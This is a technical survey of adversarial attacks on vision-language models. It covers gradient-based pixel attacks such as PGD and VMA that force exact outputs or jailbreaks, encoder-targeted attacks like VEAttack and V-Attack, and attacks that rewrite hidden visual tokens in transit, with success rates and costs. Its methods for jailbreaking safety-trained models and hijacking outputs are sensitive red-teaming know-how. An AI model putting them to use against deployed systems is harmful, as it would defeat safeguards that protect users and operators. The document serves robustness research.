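# Attacks on vision-language models through image pixels and through hidden visual tokens

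## How an image becomes hidden visual tokens, and where an attacker can intervene

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, answer questions about charts and extract data from scanned documents. Most VLMs combine a vision encoder, which turns an image into a list of vectors, with a large language model, which generates an answer from those vectors and the user's text. Researchers call these vectors visual tokens. Each one usually corresponds to a small patch of the image, and users never see them.

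An attacker can interfere with a vision-language model by changing the image's pixels or by overwriting the visual tokens after the encoder produces them. Pixel changes, often too faint for a person to notice, can make the model misdescribe the picture or comply with a request it should refuse. Papers often describe the two attacks in nearly the same words, but overwriting tokens requires access to the system running the model, while anyone who can upload a picture can change its pixels.

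### One image through LLaVA-1.5

LLaVA-1.5-7B is a convenient example because its weights are public and its parts are simple. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it from a vision encoder called CLIP, a language model called Vicuna and a small network that connects them. Much stronger models have appeared since, but most use some version of this layout, which researchers call adapter-based.

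When someone uploads a photograph, software first resizes it to 336 × 336 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. We call the result x. Any change an attacker makes to the original file has to survive this step, which also varies between installations. According to Hugging Face's *LLaVa* page, part of the manual for a widely used code library, users should switch on a padding option if they want to match the original implementation's outputs. Two copies of the model with identical weights can therefore compute different tokens from the same file.

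The vision encoder, E, cuts x into 24 rows of 24 patches, 576 in all, each 14 × 14 pixels. E then processes the patches through 24 layers, while the language model has 32 (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026). In every encoder layer, self-attention lets each patch's vector take in information from the others, so an attacker who changes the pixels in one corner can in principle affect all 576 vectors. When Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) grouped the encoder's vectors, or tokens, by similarity in *Break the Visual Perception*, tokens from the same object or region tended to fall into the same cluster. LLaVA takes the vectors from the encoder's second-to-last layer and discards an extra one that CLIP uses to summarise the whole image, leaving 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each.

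Vectors of that length do not fit the language model, whose word vectors have 4,096 numbers. The projector, P, closes the gap. In the first LLaVA it was a single matrix W, and *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes the whole operation as one multiplication of the encoder's output by W. Liu and colleagues put a two-layer network in its place and saw modest gains. P converts each token separately with the same weights, so any mixing between patches has already happened inside E. Its output is the sequence of visual tokens:

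V = P(E(x))

The last component, g, is the language model Vicuna. The user's text, q, contains placeholders where the image belongs, and the software replaces them with the rows of V. Vicuna then processes the visual and word vectors as one sequence. It computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one, appends it and repeats. We write the resulting output as g(V, q). A piece of text can enter the model only as one of the 32,064 vectors in its vocabulary table (the size comes from the model's settings file, Hugging Face's *llava-1.5-7b-hf / config.json*), whereas a row of V can take any value that P can output.

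The sizes at each stage are as follows.

| Stage | Shape | Numbers in total |
|---|---|---|
| Resized image, x | 336 × 336 × 3 | 338,688 |
| Encoder output, E(x) | 576 × 1,024 | 589,824 |
| Visual tokens, V | 576 × 4,096 | 2,359,296 |

The documentation confirms these figures. The settings file lists an image size of 336 and an encoder width of 1,024, and the manual gives a sequence length of 576 for one image. The settings that Hugging Face hosts for a model built on LLaVA-1.5-7B show a width of 4,096. *X-LLaVA* (2024) reports an encoder output of 576 × 1,024 and a projector output of 576 × 5,120. The projector output is wider there because the 13-billion-parameter language model has wider word vectors than the 7-billion one.

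Each patch's 588 pixel values become 1,024 numbers and then 4,096. V therefore has about seven times as many numbers as the image, which suggests that most possible values of V do not correspond to any image.

Other adapter-based models produce different numbers of visual tokens. BLIP-2 and related models use a module called a Q-Former to condense the encoder's output into fewer tokens. Some newer models instead produce more tokens for larger images. In *Vision Token Manipulation Attacks on Cloud-Edge Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 1,225 visual tokens per image when they ran one such model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on a text-reading benchmark.

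In all these designs, a small change in x produces a small, computable change in V and in the probabilities that g assigns. *Compression Tells Intelligence* (2026), a review of visual coding, lists this differentiability among the advantages of continuous visual tokens because it makes them easy to build into larger models. It also lets an attacker who has the weights calculate the gradient, which shows which way to nudge each of the 338,688 pixel values to make a chosen answer more likely.

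### Models that use a fixed codebook

Early-fusion models break this smooth path. They too compute a vector for each part of the image, but then swap it for the closest entry in a fixed list, the codebook. In the notation of *Decoupling Vision and Language* (2026), with zᵢ for the i-th patch's vector and c₁ to c_K for the codebook's entries, the swap is

zᵢ → c_k, where k is the index that minimises ‖zᵢ − c_k‖₂

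and the language model receives only the chosen entries, or their index numbers, much as it receives words.

Meta's Chameleon is the standard example in the attack literature. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) describes how it encodes an image into 1,024 vectors and replaces each with a discrete token. Each token is chosen from a codebook of K entries and carries at most log₂ K bits, so the size of the codebook limits how much information about each part of the image can reach the language model.

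The swap is a step function. If an attacker changes a pixel slightly, zᵢ moves slightly, but its nearest entry usually stays the same, so the language model receives the same input as before. If zᵢ crosses a boundary, the entry changes all at once. In both cases, the gradient carries no useful information back to the pixels. This makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it. Rando and colleagues trained a small differentiable network to imitate the swap and took gradients through that network instead.

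Authors disagree about what "early fusion" means. Rando and colleagues use it for models that turn every kind of input into tokens from a shared vocabulary and train on all of them from scratch. An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, a survey of multimodal designs, place LLaVA at the opposite end and call it late fusion. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) calls LLaVA early fusion because image and text meet before the language model's first layer. Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?*, apply "early-fusion pretraining" to recent Qwen and Kimi models, and treat discrete image tokens as a separate and more ambitious step. For an attacker, the label matters less than whether the image passes through a codebook before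 it reaches the language model, which "early fusion" in Rando and colleagues' sense implies.

Most current models have no codebook. An and colleagues still called encoder-based fusion the dominant approach in May 2026, and *Compression Tells Intelligence* finds continuous tokens in nearly all modern multimodal models. This could change, since by October 2026 Zou and colleagues had trained a model that represents each patch with sixteen codebooks at once and is competitive with Qwen3-VL, a strong continuous model, even at reading fine print. Results on LLaVA-style systems may not fully carry over to such designs.

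### What an attacker wants, knows and can change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model produce a wrong output. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the particular output the attacker wants. A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it should refuse.

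How much an attack matters in practice depends on its threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Published threat models differ widely. Rando and colleagues assume an attacker who has the complete model, wants one image that will jailbreak it for any harmful request, and may submit any image, even one that looks like static. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows only the vision encoder, accepts any wrong answer, and must change the image only subtly. Zhang and colleagues place the attacker on the network link between a device that computes the visual tokens and a cloud server that runs the language model. This attacker has no access to the model at either end but can rewrite a share of the tokens in transit, 10% in most of the experiments, as long as V keeps its shape.

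Three labels describe how much an attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows all of it, a grey-box attacker knows a part such as the encoder, and a black-box attacker knows none of the internals. Grey-box knowledge is often easy to get, because many VLMs use the same few public encoders, which anyone can download. The labels describe only knowledge, so a threat model must state separately what the attacker can modify. For example, the eavesdropper in Zhang and colleagues' scenario is black-box but can write directly to V, which a white-box attacker limited to pixels cannot do.

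The perturbation budget limits the size of the change. For pixels it is usually a bound on a norm, ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where δ is what the attacker adds to the image x. With p = ∞, no pixel value may change by more than ε, and with p = 2, the Euclidean length of the whole change may not exceed ε. The budget is a proxy for how hard the attack is to notice, and Wang and colleagues caution that a large ε may give the attack away. Rando and colleagues set no budget, which is reasonable for an attacker who has no benign image to preserve. For tokens, the budget may also be a bound on a norm, or it may limit how many tokens change. With a limit of 10%, an attacker could change 57 of the 576 tokens in LLaVA-1.5. No formula converts an ε on pixels into a budget on tokens, so "a small perturbation" can mean quite different things in two papers.

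Attackers who lack the target's weights often build the attack on a surrogate, a model they can inspect, and then try it on the target. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) calls this a transfer attack. The attack transfers if it succeeds on the target, which was not used to build it. Wang and colleagues' images mislead several VLMs, but those VLMs all use the encoder on which the attack was built, so the attacker already knew part of each target. Success against a model with an unrelated encoder would be harder to achieve and a much stronger result.

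### Where the change is made and where the objective is measured

An attacker must choose whether to change the pixels or the tokens. The attacker must also choose an objective, a quantity for the search to increase or decrease, which can be measured on the model's text output or on the tokens. Papers often treat these two choices as one. Separating them gives three types of attack, where Δ is a change made directly to V.

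| Attack | What the attacker changes | Where the objective is measured |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack on the output | x becomes x + δ | Text output, g(P(E(x + δ)), q) |
| Encoder-targeted pixel attack | x becomes x + δ | Encoder tokens, E(x + δ) |
| Hidden-token attack | V becomes V + Δ | Text output, g(V + Δ, q), or the tokens |

Rando and colleagues' attack is in the top row. They adjust the image until the model is likely to begin its reply with a phrase of agreement, which requires gradients through the entire model. Encoder-targeted attacks need only E. For example, one of Wang and colleagues' objectives pushes each encoder token of the altered image as far as possible from the corresponding token of the clean one, within the pixel budget. The calculation uses neither the language model nor the user's question, so a single image can spoil the answers to many different questions. However,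 the attack is indirect, because the attacker disturbs the tokens and can only hope that the text goes wrong as a result.

Hidden-token attacks can have either kind of objective. In one experiment, Gupta and colleagues optimised noise on the projector's output so that the language model would produce harmful text. Zhang and colleagues' eavesdropper cannot compute the text output, so it picks which tokens to corrupt with a formula that uses only V. Both attacks belong in the same row because both require the ability to write to V, which is far rarer than the ability to send an image. A website visitor normally cannot write to V, but the person who runs the model can. For example, Hugging Face's code accepts ready-made vectors in place of text through an option called inputs_embeds.

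A paper's title is a poor guide to which type of attack it describes. *Break the Visual Perception: Adversarial Attacks Targeting Encoded Visual Tokens of Large Vision-Language Models* names its method VT-Attack, for "Visual Tokens Attack", but the method changes only pixels. The name is partly accurate because any pixel attack changes the tokens indirectly, by Δ = P(E(x + δ)) − P(E(x)). But the attacker chooses δ and has to accept the resulting Δ, whereas a hidden-token attacker chooses Δ directly. Many papers that advertise attacks on visual tokens or visual features are encoder-targeted pixel attacks, and the quickest way to check is to look in the method section for the variable that the budget constrains.

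Gupta and colleagues' terminology causes a different confusion. They distinguish data-space attacks, which add a perturbation before the model computes its internal representation, from representation-space attacks, which add it afterwards. For adapter-based VLMs, this distinction does not match the one between pixels and tokens, because Gupta and colleagues treat text as the data and the image itself as something close to a perturbation of the language model's representations. They use this view to explain why image jailbreaks so rarely transfer. Their tables can therefore list an ordinary adversarial image as a representation-space attack, even though the attacker changed only pixels.

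## Changing pixels to control the model's output

The most direct pixel attack measures its objective on the model's text. A white-box attacker picks an image x, a question q and the exact text y that the model should produce, then searches for a small change δ that makes y as likely as possible:

maximise log p(y | x + δ, q), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here p is the probability that the language model assigns to y given the visual tokens P(E(x + δ)) and the question. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and x + δ must stay within that range as well as within the budget.

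### The search, step by step

The model writes y one piece at a time, so the log-probability of the whole text is a sum over its pieces:

log p(y | x + δ, q) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x + δ, q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Letting the model generate its own text and differentiating through that process is very slow, because each piece of text depends on the one before. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Hijacking*, describe the usual shortcut, teacher forcing. The attacker appends the target text to the question and, in a single pass, computes the probability of each piece given that all the earlier pieces are correct.

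Backpropagation then goes from that number back through the language model to V, then through the projector and the encoder, and produces one gradient value for each pixel value. A positive gradient means that raising that pixel value slightly makes y more likely. The model's weights stay fixed.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the gradient to update the image:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ log p(y | xₖ, q)) )

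The sign function discards the size of each gradient value, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same small step α. The projection Π then clips any value that is more than ε from its original or outside the valid range. The attacker repeats this up to a few hundred times. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) allows 500 steps and stops early once every token of the target is the model's top choice. Saving the result as an ordinary image file rounds each value, which can undo an attack that barely succeeded.

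Most image files store each red, green and blue value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets each value move by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range, and a budget of 1/255 lets it move by at most one. 8/255 is a convention in research on both VLMs and image classifiers, and many papers also report 4/255 and 16/255. Changes within the 8/255 budget can still be noticeable, because the same noise shows up more easily on a clear sky than on gravel.

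### Why such small changes are enough

Suppose that a model were just a linear score, s(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, with n = 338,688 pixel values and weights of size 0.0001, some positive and some negative. Changing one pixel value by 8/255 shifts the score by about 0.000003. But if the attacker moves every value in the direction of its own weight, all the shifts add up:

338,688 × 0.0001 × 8/255 ≈ 1.06

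If the score is the log-odds of one answer over another, a shift of 1.06 multiplies the odds by 2.9 and raises a 50% probability to 74%. Random noise of the same size typically shifts the score by only about 0.0018, nearly 600 times less, because the contributions from different pixels mostly cancel. A model can therefore tolerate a grainy photograph and still fail on an equally strong perturbation computed to attack it.

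An attacker changes a linear score the most by moving every value by its full allowance, which is why PGD uses the sign function. A real VLM is not linear, so the gradient takes the place of w. Because the gradient changes as the image changes, the attacker takes many small steps and recomputes it at each one.

Text can't be adjusted in small, continuous steps as pixels can, and the first attacks on VLMs in 2023 showed the effect of this difference. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, used PGD to make three early open models produce toxic phrases in every trial. The best text attack they tested succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, LLaVA's language model. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, forced captions of their choice with pixel changes of at most 1/255, using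 5,000 iterations of a PGD variant. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, trained single images that made LLaVA output a chosen sentence whatever the user asked. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that targeted-caption attacks still succeed nearly 100% of the time against LLaVA with its original encoder.

### Why a sentence is harder to force than a label

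An attack on an image classifier only has to make one wrong label outscore the others, but an attack on a VLM has to make each token of the target text outscore the rest of the model's vocabulary. The same δ has to work for all of these tokens, and a pixel change that helps the third may hurt the ninth.

The errors also compound. If the model gives each of 20 pieces a probability of 95% and the software samples from those probabilities, the full text appears only 36% of the time. Software that always takes the most likely piece is easier to attack, because each target piece only has to be more likely than any alternative. Even then, one wrong piece prevents an exact match and changes the context for everything after it.

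Wang, Liu and colleagues measured the effect of target length using targets made of random words. Their attack, which is stronger than PGD, succeeded more than 90% of the time on the original question for targets of up to 60 words, and less often for longer ones. Jailbreaks largely avoid this problem because the attacker forces only the opening words of agreement, and the model often continues by itself.

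### The Vision-language model Manipulation Attack

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to control the model's output exactly in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, a paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. They first tried plain PGD on LLaVA with random pairs of prompts and images, but it failed to produce the target texts. They attribute this to the projection step and to errors that build up over many approximate steps. When a pixel value is already at its limit and the gradient points outwards, PGD pushes the value past the limit and clips it straight back, so the search follows a jerky path and can get stuck.

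Their method, the Vision-language model Manipulation Attack (VMA), gets rid of the projection through a change of variables:

x_adv = l + σ(z) · (u − l)

For each pixel value, l and u are the lowest and highest values that the budget and the valid range allow. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) always lies between 0 and 1, so the attacker can search over any number z and x_adv will stay within the budget. The pixel values don't need clipping, and the formula is smooth everywhere.

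VMA also replaces the sign step with Adam, a standard optimiser for training neural networks. Leaving out small corrections, and with g for the gradient of the target's probability with respect to z, each step is

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
z ← z + α · m/√v

The first line averages recent gradients, so a pixel whose gradient keeps changing sign hardly moves. The second line tracks how large the gradients have been, and dividing by √v gives each pixel its own step size.

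Wang, Wang and colleagues tested the two changes separately on Phi-3, a small open model. With neither, the attack succeeded 71% of the time and took 104 steps on average. The change of variables alone gave 79% and 71 steps, momentum alone 88% and 45 steps, and the two together 96% and 26 steps. Momentum evidently accounts for most of the improvement. The 71% success rate with neither change also suggests that plain PGD failed on LLaVA partly because of the model and the settings.

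The main experiment combined five prompts, ten images and ten target sentences on each of four open models: LLaVA, Phi-3, Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL. VMA's success rate averaged just over 90%, ranging from 78% to 100% across pairings of model and prompt. Wang, Wang and colleagues then used the same search for other purposes by choosing different targets. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the four models, as judged by GPT-4o.

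| Task | Unaltered image | ε = 4/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak, AdvBench requests | 1–43% | 88–100% | 88–100% |
| Jailbreak, MM-SafetyBench requests | 4–40% | 81–90% | 86–94% |
| Hijacking: the model does a different task | 24–81% | 67–98% | 82–99% |
| Hallucination: the model denies a visible object | 0–7% | 99–100% | 97–100% |
| "Privacy breach" | 0% | 71–99% | 99–100% |
| Refusal of harmless questions | 0–1% | 88–97% | 98–100% |
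| Nonsense descriptions, to protect artworks | 0% | 78–90% | 93–99% |

They also suppressed the marker that ends a reply. At 4/255, more than 70% of these attempts kept the model writing until it reached a 10,000-token limit, which wastes the operator's computing time.

Phi-3 already met the criterion for one hijacking task on 81% of unaltered images, so the attack accounts for only part of its 98% success rate. The privacy result is also weaker than its name implies, because in the paper's example different models return the same biography word for word. This suggests that the attacker supplied the text as the target and that the models leaked no stored data.

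Wang, Liu and colleagues later ran PGD and VMA as baselines for their own attack, using a budget of 16/255, five target replies and two sets of images and questions. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply matched the target character for character.

| Model | PGD, VLGuard | VMA, VLGuard | PGD, VQAv2 | VMA, VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69% | 99% | 66% | 92% |
| InternVL-2.5 | 93% | 94% | 92% | 45% |
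| Qwen2.5-VL | 27% | 86% | 38% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 96% | 98% | 98% | 94% |

VMA clearly outperforms PGD on LLaVA, the model on which VMA's inventors saw PGD fail. Results elsewhere are mixed, and on VQAv2 plain PGD beats VMA on three of four models. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that with a fixed step size, the loss falls normally at first but starts to swing up and down after 100 to 200 steps, so the attack alternates between success and failure. Using Adam or shrinking the step size during the search damps these swings. Their own attack shrinks the step size and keeps the projection. Plain PGD's main weakness is therefore probably its fixed step size.

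Wang, Wang and colleagues present VMA as the first attack to control every token of a VLM's output. This claim seems inconsistent with the work of Bailey and colleagues, who had already forced a model to output an exact sentence in 2023. Their attack succeeded 0% of the time with pixel changes of up to 2/255, 94% at 4/255 and 99% at 8/255. They measured these rates on prompts they had not used to build the image, which is a harder test than VMA's main experiment. VMA's advances are its speed and the range of texts and tasks it covers.

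### Untargeted, universal and unrestricted images

In an untargeted attack, the attacker searches for pixel changes that make the correct answer less likely. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) uses this kind of attack, with full access to the model, a fixed prompt and a limit on how much each pixel can change. An untargeted attack is easier than a targeted one because many outputs count as success.

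Forcing the model to output a particular text is harder, and the image may then work only for the question used to build it. In VLGuard tests by Wang, Liu and colleagues, VMA's success rate on LLaVA-1.5 was 99% for the original question, 51% for rephrased versions and 9% for unrelated questions. On InternVL-2.5, the rates were 94%, 4% and almost zero. PGD did better than VMA on rephrased questions for InternVL-2.5, at 34%, so VMA may fit the original question too closely.

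Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar found a related weakness in Qwen3-VL, a newer model. They used PGD to make it name a chosen object, such as a cat in a photograph of a dog, and then asked further questions about the same image. An attack counted only if the model named the cat, confirmed that there was a cat and denied that there was a dog. About 24% of attacks succeeded with a perturbation budget of 4/255, and the rate was about the same at 16/255. They attribute this to the objective, which rewards the word "cat" but does nothing to remove the dog. The stopping rule may also contribute, since the search ends as soon as the label is the top choice, however much of the budget is left.

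A universal image works across many prompts. To build one, the attacker adds up the objective over a set Q of training prompts:

maximise Σ log p(y_q | x + δ, q), summed over all q in Q

The target y_q can be the same for every prompt or depend on it, as when a jailbreak's target is a phrase of agreement that repeats each request. Bailey and colleagues drew on 52,000 ordinary instructions to train their exact-sentence images and tested them on 1,000 others. Far fewer prompts can be enough for a jailbreak. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) describes training an image on 25 harmful requests and testing it on another 100. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, considers universal jailbreaks a stronger threat than single-use ones because attackers can reuse them with little adaptation.

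Wang, Liu and colleagues get a similar result with only three versions of the question. They noticed that when an image kept working on a new question, some of the model's middle layers still gave more attention to the image than to the words, and that this pattern broke down when the image stopped working. So their attack adds a term that rewards attention to the visual tokens, and on InternVL-2.5 it succeeds on 96% of unrelated questions. In a separate test on one target reply, removing the term cut success on unrelated questions from nearly 100% to 14%.

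Unrestricted images, like those of Rando and colleagues, suit a user who wants to jailbreak a model and doesn't need to hide the attack from anyone. Someone who plants an image on a web page, or hopes that a victim will upload it, usually needs it to look normal. A patch is a compromise because the attacker can change a small square without limit but must leave the rest of the image alone. Bailey and colleagues made the model output their sentence 95% of the time with a fixed patch covering 7% of the image. When the patch could appear anywhere, it had to cover about half the image.

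Removing the limit on pixel changes can make a jailbreak less effective. In the same experiments, unrestricted images made the model output the exact sentence every time but jailbroke it on only 64% of requests, compared with 92% when pixel changes were limited to 8/255. Bailey and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the model repeated the phrase of agreement without going on to answer.

### What the attack costs

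The attacker needs the weights of the complete model, and the gradient calculation should also include the resizing and other preparation of the image. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar rewrote the image preparation software in differentiable form for each model they attacked. If the model uses a codebook, the attacker also needs a differentiable substitute for it.

Memory is the next constraint. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter language model take up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and backpropagation also has to store intermediate results from its layers for hundreds of visual tokens. Covering several prompts takes more memory and time. With three versions of the question, the attack by Wang, Liu and colleagues used 1.4 times as much memory as PGD and took 3.5 times as long per step. Bailey and colleagues trained each exact-sentence image for up to 12 hours on one 80-gigabyte data-centre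 GPU. That much computation is reasonable for a universal image that an attacker can reuse, but it is a lot for an image that answers one question on one model. Images built this way rarely work on a different model.

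## Changing pixels to disrupt or redirect the vision encoder

Most of the computation in attacks on the model's output happens in the language model. Pixel attacks that target the vision encoder avoid that computation by measuring their objective on the encoder's tokens.

In the simplest version, called VEAttack, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, look for the small change δ that turns the encoder's patch tokens as far as possible from their original direction:

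minimise cos( E(x + δ), E(x) ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The attacker again searches with PGD. At δ = 0 the two outputs are identical, so the similarity is at its maximum and the gradient is zero, and the attacker has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image. The search needs no prompt, correct answer or target text.

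### What the attacker saves and gives up

The encoder is usually a small part of the model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) reports the latest measurements, from August. In the four open models attacked, the encoder holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, a full-model attack used 44–47% of the memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU (about 35 to 38 gigabytes), while an encoder-only attack used 13–16% (about 10 to 13 gigabytes).

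It was also faster, taking about 100 seconds to produce an adversarial image for Qwen2.5-VL, while the full-model attack ran for more than 20 minutes without success. These times don't give a reliable speed ratio because the slower attack never finished. Full-model attacks can work on this family of models, though. Wang, Liu and colleagues used one to force exact replies from a Qwen2.5-VL model.

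Mei and colleagues estimated that a strong full-model attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B would take 41.9 hours on a full set of photographs from COCO, a standard captioning benchmark, compared with 5.3 hours for VEAttack with 50 steps. The full-model attack did more harm, cutting accuracy on questions about text in images to zero, while VEAttack left it at 9.4%. Adding the language model's internal states to VEAttack's objective made it 3.7 times slower and barely changed the results.

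The attacker loses control over the wording in return for these savings. In Mei and colleagues' examples, a full-model attack on captions tends to keep the original subject or sentence structure, whereas VEAttack produces captions about unrelated things that the attacker can't choose, such as a game controller.

Some control returns if the attacker picks a second image and pulls the tokens towards it:

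minimise ‖E(x + δ) − E(x_target)‖²

Zini and colleagues tried this on 1,000 randomly paired images and used a small language model to judge whether the resulting description matched the target image. The targeted attack's success rate ranged from about 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision to 47% on Granite-Vision. Untargeted attacks succeeded at least 93% of the time on all four models. Even the smallest budget was about 13/255, and the paper includes no control with random noise of the same size, so the untargeted figures may be somewhat inflated.

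A targeted attack can make the model describe a tank as an ambulance, but it can't make the model output a specific sentence. Attackers also use this kind of feature matching against closed commercial models.

### Why VEAttack targets patch tokens

Several earlier attacks targeted the class token, CLIP's summary of the whole image. This is a natural choice for fooling CLIP as a classifier, but LLaVA discards the class token, so these attacks affect its language model only through side effects on the patch tokens.

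Mei and colleagues tested the alternatives on LLaVA-1.5-7B with a budget of 4/255. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches that of human-written captions and can exceed 100. Attacking the class token cut the score from 115.5 to 25.5, attacking both kinds of token cut it to 10.5, and attacking only the patch tokens cut it to 7.1. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues found the same order of effectiveness for DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, on both classification and image segmentation.

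Mei and colleagues also give two theoretical arguments. The first concerns the projector, which they treat as a single matrix W, as in the original LLaVA. If the attack changes one patch's token by d, the projector's output for that patch changes by dW. Because W maps 1,024 numbers to 4,096 and has full rank, it can't shrink d by more than its smallest singular value, σ_min. Squaring the lengths and adding them up over all patches gives

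‖ΔV‖ ≥ σ_min(W) · ‖ΔE‖

where ΔE is the change in the encoder's tokens and ΔV the change in the visual tokens that the language model reads. They measured a σ_min of about 0.597, which would mean that at least 60% of the shift gets through. But they took this measurement on LLaVA-1.5, whose projector has two layers with a nonlinear step between them, and the single-matrix proof doesn't cover that design. The bound also stops at V, so it can't show that the answer will change.

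The second argument explains why the class token is a poor target. Suppose that the class token pays equal attention to all n patches. Each patch then supplies about 1/n of what the class token collects, so a push on the class token reaches each patch at roughly 1/n of its strength. After following the change backwards and forwards through one attention layer, Mei and colleagues bound the shift in each patch token at about 3/n of the push. Adding up n such shifts as lengths multiplies this by √n:

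‖change in patch tokens‖ / ‖change in class token‖ ≤ about 3/√n

With LLaVA's 576 patches, the ratio is at most about one eighth. The constant 3 assumes that one of the layer's matrices has a norm of 1, but their own measurement of 1.23 would raise the constant to about 4. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models under Visual Token Compression* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also describes attention in real encoders as highly peaked, which is far from equal. For both reasons, the experiment is better evidence than the proof.

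### How much damage VEAttack does

Mei and colleagues report that VEAttack reduces captioning scores by 94.5% and question-answering scores by 75.7%. These figures are relative drops in score, not attack success rates, and are averaged over OpenFlamingo-9B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.5-13B, with a budget of 4/255, 100 steps and 500 images. The question-answering figure comes from TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images. The attack did less damage on the more general VQAv2.

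| Test | Unaltered images | VT-Attack | VEAttack | Fall under VEAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 104.8 | 18.0 | 5.8 | 94.5% |
| Flickr30k captions (CIDEr) | 71.6 | 13.6 | 5.1 | 92.9% |
| TextVQA (accuracy, %) | 33.3 | 10.2 | 8.1 | 75.7% |
| VQAv2 (accuracy, %) | 66.2 | 26.5 | 36.3 | 45.2% |
| POPE, questions about which objects are present (F1) | 78.1 | 63.3 | 49.0 | 37.3% |

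VT-Attack, the earlier method by Wang and colleagues, combines three objectives. The first pushes each patch token away from its original value, and the second pushes it away from the centre of its cluster of similar tokens. Without the second, a token can move far from its original value and still remain among tokens from the same object. The third pushes the class token away from a caption of the image, so this objective requires a caption and CLIP's text encoder.

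Combining all three objectives adds little to the cluster objective alone. On LLaVA, a measure of how well the model's caption fits the original image fell from 31.9 to 20.3 with all three and to 20.6 with the cluster objective. Ignoring the prompt does give VT-Attack an advantage. On the model Otter, with a budget of 8/255, it spoiled 91% of captions, 83% of detailed descriptions and 72% of answers to general questions. A full-model attack spoiled 81% of captions but only 17% of detailed descriptions and 14% of answers. Slight random noise spoiled 9–13% of outputs.

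VEAttack is simpler and is stronger on four of the five tests in the table, but VT-Attack is clearly stronger on VQAv2. This may be partly because the two methods measure distance differently. VT-Attack uses either squared error or Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares two vectors as if they were probability distributions. When Mei and colleagues tried that divergence in VEAttack, LLaVA's VQAv2 accuracy fell to 33.2%, compared with 38.4% for cosine similarity. Cosine similarity made the attack stronger in their other tests.

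VEAttack took 8.5 hours on COCO and VT-Attack took 65, almost entirely because VEAttack used 100 steps instead of 1,000. A single step takes about the same time in both. Even ten steps of VEAttack were enough for an 84.4% reduction.

Zhang and colleagues later got weaker results with VEAttack. At 2/255, they cut LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2 from 74.5% to 55.8%, while Mei and colleagues had reported a drop from the same baseline to 42.9%. The two teams used different step sizes and scoring rules, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but VEAttack's main results clearly depend on the set-up.

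### Changing one object with V-Attack

VEAttack disturbs the whole image. An attacker may instead want the model to mistake a dog for a cat but describe everything else correctly. Patch tokens make this difficult because each one also contains information from other parts of the image.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *V-Attack*, a paper for the CVPR 2026 computer-vision conference, use a different set of vectors from inside the encoder. A self-attention layer computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys determine how much attention each token pays to the others, and the layer then mixes the values in those proportions:

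output for token i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ is the value vector of token j and Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j. The layer computes vⱼ from token j alone, before attention mixes the tokens, so vⱼ represents its own patch more faithfully than the layer's output does. It still contains some information from other patches, because earlier layers have already mixed the tokens. In an example image, the highest similarity between a value vector and the word "dog" was 0.28, compared with 0.22 for patch tokens.

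V-Attack takes the value vectors from the encoder's last layer and applies an extra round of self-attention to sharpen them. It then compares each vector with the word for the original object and keeps those whose similarity is above the midpoint between the highest and lowest. For the vectors it keeps, the search solves

maximise Σᵢ [ sᵢ(target word) − sᵢ(original word) ]

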